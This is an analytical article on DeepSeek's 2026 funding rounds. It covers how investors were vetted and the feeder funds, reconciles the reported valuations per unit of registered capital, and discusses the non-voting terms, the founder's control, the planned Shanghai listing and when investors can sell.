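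DeepSeek wanted industrial investors whose businesses could be useful to it, but some could not join the partnership directly. They first had to put their money into a fund run by an investment firm, which then joined Hangzhou Chengyan.

DeepSeek also required investment firms to submit the names of their backers, and it could turn a backer down. STAR Market Daily reports that one investor, which several firms were competing to bring in, failed DeepSeek's check and could not take part.

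DeepSeek was especially wary of special-purpose vehicles, which are companies or partnerships set up to hold a single investment. A middleman can use one to resell an allocation to people DeepSeek doesn't know. 动察Beating reports that some investors tried to enter the second round this way. DeepSeek traced their money through each layer to its source and refused them.

Some investors who passed had asked for better terms through their fund managers and were told there was essentially no room for negotiation. Investors also received relatively little information about the company. One state-owned investor withdrew because its own rules did not allow it to enter such a structure.

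The reported minimum investment is harder to believe. 动察Beating repeats a claim that Liang required at least 5 billion yuan from anyone investing directly in the second round, and notes that Stony Creek planned to invest about that much. But if CATL's three funds are counted as one investor, only six investors in the register reached 5 billion: Tencent, CATL, China Mobile, CITIC Securities, Monolith and China Life. The other 23 paid less, and CICC Pucheng's stake cost only about 500 million. Stony Creek reached 5 billion only together with GigaDevice.

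DeepSeek cannot have required the minimum of every investor. Boyu, for example, joined with 3.5 billion yuan, though it was a new investor with no obvious industrial use to DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have set the minimum early and dropped it when the round grew, or applied it only to certain newcomers.

### Inside Monolith's feeder fund

Tianjin Lisi Xingshen, the fund behind Monolith's entry in the register, is a feeder fund. It collected money from many investors and put it into Hangzhou Chengyan as a single limited partner. STAR Market Daily counted 13 listed companies among the feeder fund's backers, including the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the video platform Bilibili, the chip designer MetaX, the mining company Zijin and the bubble tea chain Mixue.

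The games company Perfect World was another backer. It said in a stock-exchange filing on 9 September that it would put 50 million yuan into Monolith's fund. It did not name DeepSeek, and described the fund's purpose as equity investment in emerging technology. Monolith had not yet settled the fund's size or found all its backers.

According to the filing, Perfect World had to pay the whole 50 million at once when the general partner asked for it. The fund lasts seven years from the first payment, until about autumn 2033. Cao Xi owns 85% of the general partner, which decides what to buy and when to sell, and Perfect World has no veto. Backers get their paid-in capital back before the fund distributes any profit.

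Perfect World warned that other partners might not pay their promised contributions, that the fund still had to register with the industry's association, and that the money would be tied up for a long time. It also listed the usual policy, market, management and operational risks. Because the filing doesn't name DeepSeek, it contains nothing about the company's losses, its chip supply or Liang's control over it, so a Perfect World shareholder could not have used it to judge the investment. The omission hardly matters for an investment of 50 million yuan, which Perfect World expected to have no significant effect on its results.

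The fund completed its registration on 15 September. Perfect World's October filing gave the fund's final size as 7.52 billion yuan and Perfect World's share of it as 0.6649%. The fund owns 7.1740% of a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, so Perfect World's indirect stake in DeepSeek is about 0.008%.

Zhihu was the backer that named DeepSeek. Its board stated in a Hong Kong announcement on 23 November, reproduced in 金融界's *知乎-W(02390.HK)通过基金间接投资DeepSeek* (2026), that the Xingshen fund had indirectly acquired a "low single-digit" percentage of DeepSeek. That is consistent with the 1.24% implied by the register (7.1740% of 17.265%). The announcement is the firmest link between the partnership's entries and an actual investment in DeepSeek, because a listed company is answerable for what it states.

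Zhihu also disclosed that it held less than 30% of the fund. 动察Beating puts Zhihu's planned commitment at 1.5 billion yuan, which would be about 20% of the fund. That would make Zhihu's investment 30 times Perfect World's and give it an indirect stake of about 0.25% in DeepSeek.

Neither of Perfect World's filings states a management fee or the manager's share of any profit. At the price Tencent paid, the fund's stake cost 7.5 billion yuan, leaving only about 20 million of the fund's 7.52 billion. A 1% annual fee would come to 75 million yuan in the first year. Unless Monolith charges almost nothing, it must collect its fee from the backers separately or take it out of the eventual proceeds. Calculating a backer's return from DeepSeek's share price alone would miss this cost.

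Shixiang's fund had a larger surplus, having raised 3.65 billion yuan for a stake that cost about 3.5 billion. Perfect World and another games company, Century Huatong, together committed 750 million yuan to it, according to 东方财富网's *两大A股游戏龙头押注同一投资基金 或意在DeepSeek* (2026). When the two companies announced this in October, the connection to DeepSeek was still speculation. According to 动察Beating, a Century Huatong subsidiary committed 650 million of the total, which leaves 100 million from Perfect World, twice what it put into Monolith's fund.

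Other listed companies did the same with the new funds that Monolith, Shixiang, Loyal Valley and Stony Creek were raising. 动察Beating mentions a planned 500 million yuan from Dahua, a surveillance camera maker, and 50 million from Zhongwang, a furniture fabric maker, but does not match either company to a fund.

These feeder funds seem inconsistent with DeepSeek's refusal of special-purpose vehicles. Monolith raised the Xingshen fund while the round was open and apparently spent nearly all of it on one stake, much as a special-purpose vehicle would. The difference seems to be that DeepSeek already knew Monolith, the fund was registered with the industry's association, and DeepSeek could check the list of backers. DeepSeek evidently applied its demand for industrial usefulness less strictly here, since a bubble-tea chain or a mining company has no obvious contribution to make to a language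 model.

### What the industrial investors want

Most industrial investors are mainly interested in working with DeepSeek on technology and products, according to STAR Market Daily. People familiar with the deal told the outlet that some of the internet platforms investing, which were not named, would begin such projects after the round.

Yicai sets out what each kind of company could offer. Internet platforms could use the models in their social, content and shopping services. Phone carriers could sell them to business customers along with cloud services, and phone and appliance makers could build them into devices. The chip investors have ties to the companies that supply computing hardware. This is a journalist's interpretation of the investor list, and the investors may have other plans.

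Investors' stated aims are more modest. Zhihu's board wrote that the fund would give it access to good AI investments and a better understanding of how the technology, its products and its business models are developing. Perfect World wanted a higher return on its spare money. Some outside analysts cited by 动察Beating think CATL is interested in the large amounts of energy that computing clusters will need.

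An industrial company may not need a stake to get what it wants from DeepSeek. Tencent added DeepSeek's model to its Yuanbao chatbot and to WeChat search in February 2025, more than a year before it invested, and anyone can download the weights. A shareholder might hope for earlier access to new models, or for priority when DeepSeek's servers are busy, but no report describes a contract that promises either. Investors who have no votes and could not negotiate their terms would be relying largely on goodwill.

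STAR Market Daily reports that many investors also cited support for Chinese-made AI as a reason to invest. Those interested mainly in a financial return looked harder at the valuation and the costs. Some who had planned to take part decided to wait after factoring in taxes and other charges.

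## Working out the price: from about $50 billion to $74 billion

Investors in DeepSeek's second round paid about 42% more for a stake of the same size than investors had paid in June. This increase is hard to see in the headline valuations, which run from $10 billion in April to more than $90 billion in November, because they mix figures from early talks with agreed prices, and pre-money valuations with post-money ones.

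### April to June

On 17 April The Information put the valuation at $10 billion or more. Five days later its article *Tencent, Alibaba in Talks to Invest in DeepSeek at $20 Billion-Plus Valuation* doubled that figure. On 6 May the Financial Times reported about $45 billion, and Reuters' sources said it could be as much as $50 billion. In *How to Value DeepSeek*, the blogger genaiassembling counted four public valuations within three weeks, each higher than the last.

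There are no reports that any outsider bought equity at the lower valuations. The $10 billion figure was a minimum for a $300 million round, and the $50 billion Reuters reported was a maximum. The fivefold rise in three weeks reflects how the talks progressed, not a return that any investor could have earned.

Reuters also did not specify whether its figure included the new money. DeepSeek was expected at the time to raise $3 billion to $4 billion, so the $45 billion and $50 billion figures could be roughly the same valuation before and after adding that money.

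*Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) put the valuation at more than $50 billion when the round closed in June. A month later, Anhui Korrun, the luggage maker with an indirect stake, disclosed that the fund it had invested through paid 2.90 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, according to *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (Baptista, 2026). Dividing the payment by the stake gives a firmer valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, or $51.82 billion.

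That valuation is post-money, as Caixin reported, because an investor's percentage is a share of the company after it issues the new equity.

### What one unit cost

Ownership of DeepSeek is divided according to registered capital, so each yuan of that capital can be treated as one unit of ownership. After the first round there were 16,447,496 units. Hangzhou Chengli, the first round's holding partnership, had 8.52% of them, or about 1.401 million. Its investors reportedly paid 30 billion yuan for that stake, or about 21,400 yuan per unit.

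Korrun's disclosure gives almost the same price. Its fund paid 2.90 billion yuan for 0.8265%, or about 135,900 units, which comes to 21,333 yuan each. The small difference disappears if the partnership took in 29.9 billion yuan instead of 30 billion. Korrun's fund was probably one of those that the press reported as investing "about 3 billion", and its actual 2.90 billion would account for the missing 100 million.

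For the second round, the reported pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan divided by the same 16,447,496 units gives 30,400 yuan per unit.

Tencent's stake gives almost the same price per unit. 钛媒体 lists Tencent's nominal contribution to Hangzhou Chengyan, the second round's partnership, as 328.949 million yuan. The partnership's registered capital in yuan is 1,000 times the 3,438,974 DeepSeek units that 智东西 found it had subscribed, so Tencent's part corresponds to 328,949 units. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, or about 30,400 yuan per unit, which differs from the earlier result by less than one yuan. Unnamed people supplied both the 500 billion and 10 billion yuan figures, but the register entries connecting them are official, and wrong figures would be unlikely to match so closely.

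The unit price therefore rose from about 21,400 to 30,400 yuan, or 42%. Caijing (财经) magazine's August report, *报道：DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*, gave about 43%, the increase from 350 billion to 500 billion yuan. Most of the rise came within weeks of the first round's closing, since the minimum of 480 billion yuan that Bloomberg reported in mid-July already implied about 29,200 yuan per unit. The growth of DeepSeek's business may explain part of the rise, but the unit price alone cannot show whether the rise was justified.

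### Comparing the right valuations

The $50 billion figure is roughly DeepSeek's value after the June money arrived, while $74 billion is its value before the next round's money did. The usual error is to treat them as the same kind of number. Taking $74 billion as the value after the second round leaves out about $16 billion of cash and overstates the investors' stake. They received 17.4%, not the 21% obtained by dividing 105.5 billion yuan by 500 billion.

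Comparing the first round's post-money valuation with the second round's pre-money valuation is the right way to measure the rise in price, because both value the same units of registered capital. STAR Market Daily reported registered capital of 16.4475 million yuan in July, and IT Home found the same figure as the starting point for November's increase. DeepSeek had registered no new units in between, so the ratio of the two valuations is the rise in the unit price.

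Comparing two post-money valuations or two pre-money valuations gives a worse answer, although it looks more consistent. DeepSeek's post-money valuation rose 73%, from 351 billion to about 605 billion yuan, but 105.5 billion yuan of the increase is the new investors' cash. Its pre-money valuation rose 56%, which includes the cash from the first round.

The pre-money figure in that last comparison, 320 billion yuan, is the first-round price of 21,333 yuan per unit multiplied by the 15 million units that existed before outsiders invested (Liu, *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*).

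At the outsiders' price, Liang's reported 20 billion yuan would have bought about 940,000 units, but Hangzhou Chengli and the national AI fund account for all of the roughly 1.447 million units added in the first round. Liang may have been paying for the 5 million units he subscribed in April, or he may have put the money in without receiving new units. No source shows which. If his 20 billion counts as part of the round, the pre-money valuation was about 300 billion yuan, which is the 351 billion post-money valuation minus his 20 billion and the outsiders' 31 billion.

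### The conflicting June figures

Reports of the first round's post-money valuation range from 330 billion to 450 billion yuan. The higher the figure, the smaller the increase in valuation from the first round to the second. The table shows what two stakes would have cost at each valuation. The partnership's investors reportedly paid 30 billion yuan for their 8.52%, and Korrun's fund disclosed paying 2.90 billion yuan for its 0.8265%.

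| Post-money valuation (billion yuan) | Source | Cost of 8.52% (billion yuan) | Cost of 0.8265% (billion yuan) | Rise to 500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 330 | Yicai | 28.1 | 2.73 | 52% |
| 350.9 | Baptista, Caixin | 29.9 | 2.90 | 42% |
| About 400 | 动察Beating, Jiang | 34.1 | 3.31 | 25% |
| About 450 | Reuters, in July | 38.3 | 3.72 | 11% |

Only a valuation of 350.9 billion yuan fits both payments. It was calculated from the stake held by Korrun's fund, so it necessarily matches that fund's payment, but the partnership's 8.52% stake is a separate test. At 400 billion yuan, the partnership's investors would have had to pay 4 billion more than they reportedly did, and at 450 billion, over 8 billion more.

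The 400 billion figure is nevertheless widespread. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek二轮融资增至1000亿元，投前估值约5000亿元* (2026), which relays Caijing, also gives it. 动察Beating treats 350 billion yuan as the pre-money valuation, adds 17.5 billion for a new 5% option pool to get 367.5 billion ($54.3 billion), and puts the post-money valuation close to 400 billion. Simply adding the 51 billion raised to 350 billion gives 401 billion. But if the 350 billion already includes the investors' money, as Korrun's disclosure and the register indicate, both calculations count that money twice.

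One possible defence of the higher figure is that the register may leave out equity that DeepSeek has promised but not yet issued, which some valuations count as though it already existed. That could justify adding 17.5 billion yuan for the option pool, and another 20 billion if Liang were still due units at the outsiders' price. The total would then be about 388 billion, which is closer to 400 billion but still short of 450 billion, and it depends on two assumptions that no source confirms.

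### More equity at the same price

According to 凤凰网科技, Caijing reported on 13 October that the second round had doubled to about 100 billion yuan while the pre-money valuation stayed at about 500 billion yuan. DeepSeek was selling more units at the same price of 30,400 yuan each.

| Money raised (billion yuan) | New units (million) | Post-money valuation (billion yuan) | New investors' share | Price per unit (yuan) |
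|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.64 | 550 | 9.1% | 30,400 |
| 80 | 2.63 | 580 | 13.8% | 30,400 |
| 105.5 | 3.47 | 605.5 | 17.4% | 30,400 |

Existing stakes shrank to 82.6% of their previous percentages, compared with 90.9% if the round had stopped at 50 billion yuan. For example, Tencent's first-round investment of 10 billion yuan bought about 469,000 units at 21,333 yuan each, or 2.85% of DeepSeek. A 50 billion yuan round would have reduced this stake to 2.59%, and the actual round reduced it to 2.35%. At the second-round price, those units are worth about 14.25 billion yuan with either round size. Tencent then bought almost 329,000 more units, which brought its total investment to 20 billion yuan and its stake to about 4.0%.

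The extra cash therefore explains the increase in the post-money valuation from 550 billion to 605.5 billion, and the increase does not show that investors had come to think more highly of DeepSeek. Some of them may have been willing to pay more than the fixed price, since demand exceeded the original offer and DeepSeek responded by selling more equity instead of raising the price.

Existing owners could still lose from the larger round if DeepSeek spends the extra cash badly.

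### 605.5 billion or 615.5 billion?

After the second round, DeepSeek had 19,918,707 units, worth 605.5 billion yuan at 30,400 yuan each. The 3,471,211 new units cost 105.5 billion yuan, which matches the press reports. But those reports put the valuation at 615.5 billion yuan, which is 10 billion too high.

The higher figure comes from The Information's report of 30 October. 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) repeats it as a valuation of more than 615.5 billion yuan but does not explain how it relates to the 105.5 billion yuan raised. By November, Yicai and other outlets were calling it the post-money valuation.

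Even without the unit price, the register fits a post-money valuation of 605.5 billion yuan better than one of 615.5 billion. The new units are 17.43% of the total. Raising 105.5 billion yuan means selling 17.42% of the company at the lower valuation and 17.14% at the higher.

Monolith's fund offers a second test. At a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, each unit would cost about 30,900 yuan, and the fund's roughly 246,700 units would have cost 7.62 billion yuan, more than the 7.52 billion the whole fund raised.

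Several explanations for the extra 10 billion are possible, but none has support in the published accounts:

- The higher figure might include employee options that are not in the register. A pool of 5%, like the one created around the first round, would add about 25 billion yuan, though, so this would have to be a smaller pool that nobody has reported.
- Someone might have contributed another 10 billion without receiving units, as Liang may have done in the first round. The total raised would then be 115.5 billion, which no outlet has reported.
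- It might be a slip. The two valuations differ by a single digit.

A mistake seems the most likely explanation, but that is a guess. Currency conversion is an unlikely cause, because the money raised and the valuation were both reported in yuan and only one of them is off.

Sacra, a company-research firm, cites a Crunchbase figure of $90 billion for the October valuation. That is closer to 605.5 billion yuan (then about $90.7 billion) than to 615.5 billion (about $92.2 billion), but the rounded figure is too coarse to settle which is right. The discrepancy is under 2% of DeepSeek's value, so it hardly affects whether the company looks expensive. It matters more when using the valuation to calculate individual payments, where it would overstate Tencent's by about 165 million yuan.

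### How exchange rates move the dollar figures

The yuan gained about 2% against the dollar between May and October. Reuters used a rate of 6.8110 yuan to the dollar on 6 May, and Baptista used 6.7717 on 16 July. On 30 October 钛媒体 converted 105.5 billion yuan to $15.8 billion, which implies a rate of about 6.68. By 20 November, Yicai's figures implied about 6.71.

500 billion yuan is $73.4 billion at the May exchange rate and $74.9 billion at the late-October rate. The agreed price in yuan is the same, so two reports can differ by about a billion dollars without DeepSeek having renegotiated. The same change in the exchange rate puts the first round's 350.88 billion yuan between $51.5 billion and $52.5 billion.

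Rounding can distort the comparison more than the exchange rate does. The rise from $50 billion to $74 billion is 48%, six points more than the rise in the unit price, mostly because the $50 billion is a rounded estimate from May rather than the closing figure. The comparison also depends on the date of each figure. Sacra's page still shows $51.82 billion at the top as DeepSeek's 2026 valuation, and the $90 billion figure from October appears further down.

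## What investors signed, and when they can sell

A backer of DeepSeek's second round can be three steps away from the company. The bubble-tea chain Mixue is a limited partner in Monolith's feeder fund, which is a limited partner in Hangzhou Chengyan, the second round's holding partnership. Hangzhou Chengyan owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. Tencent joined Hangzhou Chengyan through a subsidiary rather than a feeder fund, but has no more voting power in DeepSeek than Mixue does.

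Liang controls Hangzhou Chengyan through its general partner, Hangzhou Chengce, of which he owns 99%. Hangzhou Chengce subscribed 5,000 yuan of the partnership's original registered capital. 郑 reports that its share is now about 0.0001%, which matches 5,000 yuan out of today's 3.44 billion, so Hangzhou Chengce apparently added nothing when the investors joined. Its stake is worth about 150,000 yuan at the price they paid, and it gives Liang the votes on equity that the investors bought for about 104.5 billion yuan.

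Hangzhou Chengli, the first round's partnership, works the same way. Liang manages it, and Tencent owns a little over 30% of it, according to 动察Beating.

The only outside investor with a vote is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which appears in DeepSeek's list of shareholders. It has invested about 2 billion yuan over the two rounds, a tenth as much as Tencent. As a direct shareholder, it can also ask DeepSeek for its accounts under Chinese law. A limited partner can ask only for the partnership's accounts, which would contain little besides the stake in DeepSeek, so any other investor who wants DeepSeek's figures needs a contract that provides them.

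### The reported terms

Nobody has published the contracts. The terms come from people who described them to reporters, and most of those descriptions concern the first round.

| Term | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No vote in DeepSeek | Documented, except for the national AI fund | Documented |
| Priority access to financial information | Documented | Undocumented |
| Priority in later funding rounds | Documented | Undocumented |
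| Five-year lock-up unless DeepSeek lists earlier | Documented, except for the national AI fund | Undocumented |
| No recruiting of DeepSeek's staff | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Little room to negotiate | Undocumented | Documented |

According to 金融界's account of the June deal, investors gave up their votes in return for priority access to financial information and a priority right to invest in later rounds. That right became useful within weeks, when DeepSeek offered second-round allocations to its earlier backers first.

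For the second round, 郑 reports only that DeepSeek again separated investment from voting rights. The other June terms may also have carried over, but DeepSeek was in a stronger position by then and had less reason to offer investors anything in return. STAR Market Daily reported that investors received little information and failed to win better terms, which is consistent with DeepSeek's stronger position.

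Reports of the lock-up differ, and the difference could move the first-round investors' exit by two years. 动察Beating describes a plain five-year term, which would run until 2031. The Information, as summarised by 智东西 in October, reports that the five years apply unless DeepSeek lists earlier. The second version is more detailed and probably complete, since someone retelling it could easily drop the exception.

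The accounts in 金融界, 动察Beating and 智东西 mention no promise by investors not to recruit DeepSeek's staff. Such a promise would have made sense, given why the company began raising money. Liang told investors that keeping the team stable was the one interest the company could not give up, according to 动察Beating, and Tencent had hired Wang Bingxuan only months before it became the largest outside investor. Investors may have made a promise privately, but these accounts give no basis for assuming that the company has this protection.

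### Liang's share of the money and of the votes

Liang's economic share is the part of DeepSeek's value that he owns. His voting share is larger because he also directs the votes on equity that other people own.

动察Beating put Liang's total holding after the first round at more than 75%. He held about 31% directly and the rest through an entity called Ningbo Cheng'en. The second round cut every existing stake to 82.6% of its former size, which leaves Liang with about 62%. If we start from the 84% that 慢放 calculated for April and dilute it twice, we get about 63%. Both results are estimates because neither outlet shows the full ownership of Ningbo Cheng'en.

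The register is firmer evidence of who holds the equity. In the table, the shares for both partnerships and Liang's direct holding follow from the register entries. The national AI fund's share is based on the assumption that the fund bought all the second-round equity that Hangzhou Chengyan did not.

| Holder | Share of DeepSeek after both rounds | Who directs the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, directly | 25.6% | Liang |
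| Other owners from before the first round, including Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.7% | Probably Liang, at least for most of it |
| Hangzhou Chengli | 7.0% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 17.3% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| National AI fund | 0.4% | The fund |

Liang directs between about 86% and 99.6% of the votes. The lower figure includes only the equity that is economically his (62%) and the two partnerships' stakes (7.0% and 17.3%). The higher figure also includes everything held through Ningbo Cheng'en and any other older vehicle, which leaves out only the national AI fund's stake. The difference would not matter for most decisions.

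Tencent, by contrast, owns 4.0% of DeepSeek but has no votes. About 1.65% came from the second round and 2.35%, after dilution, from the first.

The structure protects Liang against other shareholders blocking major changes at DeepSeek. His own 62% would have given him a majority without it, but Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's charter, increase its capital or approve a merger. With ordinary voting shares, the outside investors, who own about 24.7% between them, could have blocked such changes together with the owners of another 13% or so, who seem to be longstanding shareholders. A third large round would have brought the outsiders closer to blocking them alone.

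Liang's control of DeepSeek came from the stake he already had and from the partnerships, although reporters often attribute it to the size of his June investment. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, calls his 20 billion yuan a "controlling share of the raise", and Jiang writes that leading the round would keep Liang steering the company. But even if outsiders had supplied the whole 51 billion yuan and received votes, they would have owned about 14.5% of a company worth 351 billion. Liang's investment reduced how much money DeepSeek needed from others.

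### The case for founder control, and the case against

Liang has told investors that he wants control to keep DeepSeek focused on making its models more intelligent. At an online meeting in May, according to one of Jiang's sources, he said the company wanted to do anything that served this goal and had no interest in anything else. 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) reports that in July DeepSeek's management told prospective investors the company would stay with frontier research instead of short-term commercial products.

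A research programme like this is hard to defend to shareholders who can vote, because it spends heavily for years before anyone knows whether it has worked. DeepSeek also gives away model weights that it could try to sell, and competitors can use them. Some of the new investors have their own interests too. Tencent develops rival models, and the phone carriers sell cloud services that run DeepSeek's models. With votes, these companies could press for arrangements that suited them better than DeepSeek. Keeping all of them out of the decisions is a simple way to treat them equally.

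Liang also has more to lose than any investor. For every yuan that Hangzhou Chengyan's stake falls in value, his own falls by about 3.6 yuan. At a valuation of 605.5 billion yuan, his 62% of DeepSeek is worth about 375 billion on paper. The Hurun Research Institute's 27 October wealth list, which 郑 cites, put his wealth at only 280 billion, probably because Hurun valued DeepSeek at an earlier price.

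Liang may not want what his investors want. An owner who cares mainly about reaching human-level AI could reasonably spend the whole 105.5 billion yuan on a small chance of success. A China Life fund manager could reasonably object, but has no vote. The investors also can't stop DeepSeek from putting money into other companies. In August, it bought about 141 million yuan of shares in the robot maker Unitree's listing. That is a tiny fraction of the round, but the known terms set no upper limit on such investments.

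Liang also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, so if the two companies share computers or staff, he is on both sides when they set a price. Independent shareholders with votes would normally check such dealings. A stock-market listing would partly make up for the lack of that check by imposing disclosure rules, so the investors have one reason to want a listing even before they can sell.

Founder control doesn't guarantee that DeepSeek's models will stay open either. None of the reported terms requires the company to keep publishing its weights, and if Liang decided to stop, nobody could outvote him.

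Some would-be investors stayed out because of the structure, taxes or fees. It is hard to know how many did, but their absence did not lower the price, because DeepSeek had more willing buyers than it needed. Those who invested paid 42% more than the June investors had, even though investors usually expect a discount for non-voting shares that they cannot sell.

### The plan to list in Shanghai

During the first round, Liang told investors that he had not founded DeepSeek in order to list it, according to 动察Beating. But by mid-July the company was preparing to list. 华尔街见闻's *报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek was working with accountants to finish its financial statements by the end of December and planned to file for an IPO at the end of the year or in early 2027. 字母榜 adds that DeepSeek aimed to list in 2027.

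A source quoted by 金融界 in September said Liang hoped to use the proceeds to offer key staff stronger incentives. The listing would strengthen incentives even without the proceeds. The June round gave employees' options an outside price, and a listing would also give employees a market in which to sell their shares.

On 17 June, the day after the first round reportedly closed, the Shanghai Stock Exchange issued a guideline that made it easier for companies that develop large AI models to list on its STAR Market. *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026) refers to the fifth of several alternative sets of listing conditions. According to Shen, in *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*, this route is open to unprofitable developers with an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan, or about 1/150 of DeepSeek's October valuation.

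The other conditions in the exchange's guideline are mostly about technology. An applicant must have at least one large model already used at scale and hold a leading position in its industry. It can support its case with rankings in model evaluations, recent usage and downloads from the main AI communities. DeepSeek releases its weights for free, which helps its case by attracting downloads.

The guideline also requires a definite plan for making money and excludes companies whose commercial prospects are clearly inadequate. That fits poorly with what Liang told investors in May, but DeepSeek already sells access to its models and should be able to satisfy the exchange.

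字母榜 says the guideline might have been written for DeepSeek, which is plausible. It also suggests that the company raised the second round to bring in more state funds, but the guideline does not support this. It does not require state shareholders and calls only for disclosure of whether experienced professional institutions have invested.

In September DeepSeek was planning to hire Yan Wentao, from Hillhouse's venture arm, as its first chief financial officer, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026), a Reuters story. Yan, born in 1991, had backed DeepSeek's rival MiniMax, and 动察Beating reports that he also backed ByteDance and Zhipu. He has mainly been an investor, so he knows what buyers of shares ask for, but as far as these reports show, he has not run the accounts of a company this large. His duties included closing the second round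 and preparing the listing.

The end-of-year date now looks difficult. Before a Chinese company can file, the brokerage sponsoring its listing must prepare its management, accounting and internal controls for public shareholders, a process called tutoring. This normally takes at least three months. Under the securities regulator's rules, the local securities office supervises the tutoring and the records must be public. In early September, CITIC Securities had not yet signed the tutoring agreement, and a reporter for 21st Century Business Herald could not find DeepSeek on the Zhejiang securities office's website.

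In the latest report, on 19 November, STAR Market Daily said DeepSeek still planned to start the listing process before the end of the year. That could mean only registering for tutoring, which comes before filing. To file in December, DeepSeek would have had to begin tutoring by about late September or obtain an exception, so a filing in the first half of 2027 seems more likely.

### CITIC Securities as adviser and investor

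CITIC Securities, which is reportedly preparing the listing, also owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek through its investment arm and Hangzhou Chengyan. Brokerages hold such stakes through alternative-investment subsidiaries, which, as the law firm Han Kun's *证券公司私募投资基金子公司及另类投资子公司新规解读* explains, may not raise money from outside investors. The stake cost roughly 8 billion yuan, which therefore came from the brokerage's own capital.

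The exchange's guideline requires the sponsor to check the applicant's claims about its technology, market and commercial plans, and to give a clear opinion on them. CITIC would have a conflict of interest in giving that opinion, because the applicant's share price affects its own profits. The lock-up slightly weakens the incentive to give a favorable opinion, since CITIC gains nothing from a high first-day price if the price has fallen by the time it can sell.

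The 2016 rules of China's securities industry association barred a brokerage's subsidiary from investing in a company once the brokerage had signed up to handle the company's listing or begun substantive work on it. The association revised the rules in May 2024 to strengthen supervision, according to a Han Kun note, *券商私募基金子公司和另类投资子公司迎来新修订的管理规范* (2024), so it probably kept this ban.

金融界 reported that CITIC had begun due diligence by 9 September. The round closed in October, and the register recorded the investors in November. The investment came too late if due diligence counts as substantive work and the subsidiary committed its money only in October. But the subsidiary may have committed during the summer, and CITIC's formal role may not have begun in September, because no agreement had been signed. DeepSeek could also avoid the problem by appointing another sponsor.

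The prospectus will have to address this question whatever the answer, because the regulator's 2021 guideline requires a company to disclose any relationship between a recent shareholder and the firms working on its listing.

### When investors can sell

The same guideline will probably determine when the second-round investors can sell. Anyone who becomes a shareholder within the 12 months before a company files to list must promise not to transfer the new shares for 36 months after acquiring them. Han Kun's *“突击入股”新定义* (2021) explains that the earlier practice covered only the last six months before filing.

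The regulator wanted to stop well-connected people from buying shares cheaply just before a company's listing and selling them at a large profit soon afterwards. Finet, a financial news service that reproduced the guideline, quotes an official on owners hidden behind several layers of funds. Companies and their advisers must now trace these owners. DeepSeek's insistence on seeing the names behind each investment firm fits this requirement, though it also had its own reasons. The company must also disclose what each recent shareholder paid and how the parties set the price, according to *China Securities Regulatory Commission, Guidelines on the Application of Regulatory Rules* (Mok, 2021). These disclosures should settle most of the remaining arguments about the valuation.

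Hangzhou Chengyan became a shareholder in the autumn of 2026. If DeepSeek files before the autumn of 2027, the partnership cannot sell until the autumn of 2029. This applies to both Tencent's new stake and China Mobile's, because the partnership is a new shareholder even when the investor behind it is not. If DeepSeek files after that 12-month window, the ordinary rule applies and pre-listing shares can be sold a year after the listing.

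The table combines these rules with the five-year lock-up. It assumes that the lock-up ends when DeepSeek lists, as The Information reported.

| DeepSeek's filing | Earliest sale, first round | Earliest sale, second round |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 or earlier, with a listing in 2027 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2029 |
| Late summer 2027, with a listing in mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2029 |
| Early 2028, with a listing in late 2028 | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |
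| No listing | Mid-2031 | Autumn 2031, if the same lock-up applies |

A one-year delay in filing would thus make little difference to the investors. If DeepSeek never listed, they would have to wait at least two years longer to sell, and after 2031 they would still need to find a buyer. Chinese venture investors often get the right to make a company or its founder buy them out if the company does not list by a certain date, but no report mentions such a right in this round.

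动察Beating instead treats the first round's five-year wait as fixed and concludes that the June investors can't sell until 2031, two years after the second-round investors. If the exception for a listing exists, the June investors can sell a few months before the second-round investors.

The dates in the table could also be too early. STAR Market rules stop a controlling shareholder from selling for 36 months after the listing, not after the purchase. Liang controls both partnerships through their managers, so the exchange might treat their shares like his own. In that case, if DeepSeek listed in mid-2027, nobody in either partnership could sell before mid-2030. The exchange might equally look past the partnerships to the outside investors and apply the shorter period. The prospectus should state which treatment applies.

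Investors may also be unable to sell as soon as they are allowed to. The partnership owns the shares, so Hangzhou Chengce has to either sell them and distribute the cash or hand the shares to the partners. It is unknown how far an investor can insist on either. An investor who came in through a feeder fund also depends on that fund's manager. Monolith's fund lasts until about autumn 2033, which is four years after the most likely exit date, but only two years after the five-year term ends if DeepSeek never lists.

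### What a 15% return requires

Suppose an investor buys in at the post-money valuation of 605.5 billion yuan and wants to earn 15% a year, a reasonable demand for a non-voting stake in a company that loses money. After three years, the stake must be worth about 1.52 times (1.15³) what the investor paid.

| Years until the sale | Growth needed | Value of DeepSeek (billion yuan) | Price per unit of registered capital (yuan) |
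|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.52 times | 921 | 46,200 |
| 4 | 1.75 times | 1,059 | 53,200 |
| 5 | 2.01 times | 1,218 | 61,100 |

Calculating the three-year target from the pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan wrongly gives 760 billion yuan. At that valuation, the investor would have earned only about 8% a year.

These values leave out dilution. A listing normally involves selling new shares. If DeepSeek sold 10% of itself this way, the company would have to be worth about 1,023 billion yuan after three years for the investor to earn the same 15%. The required price per unit would still be 46,200 yuan, so the unit price is the better figure to follow over time.

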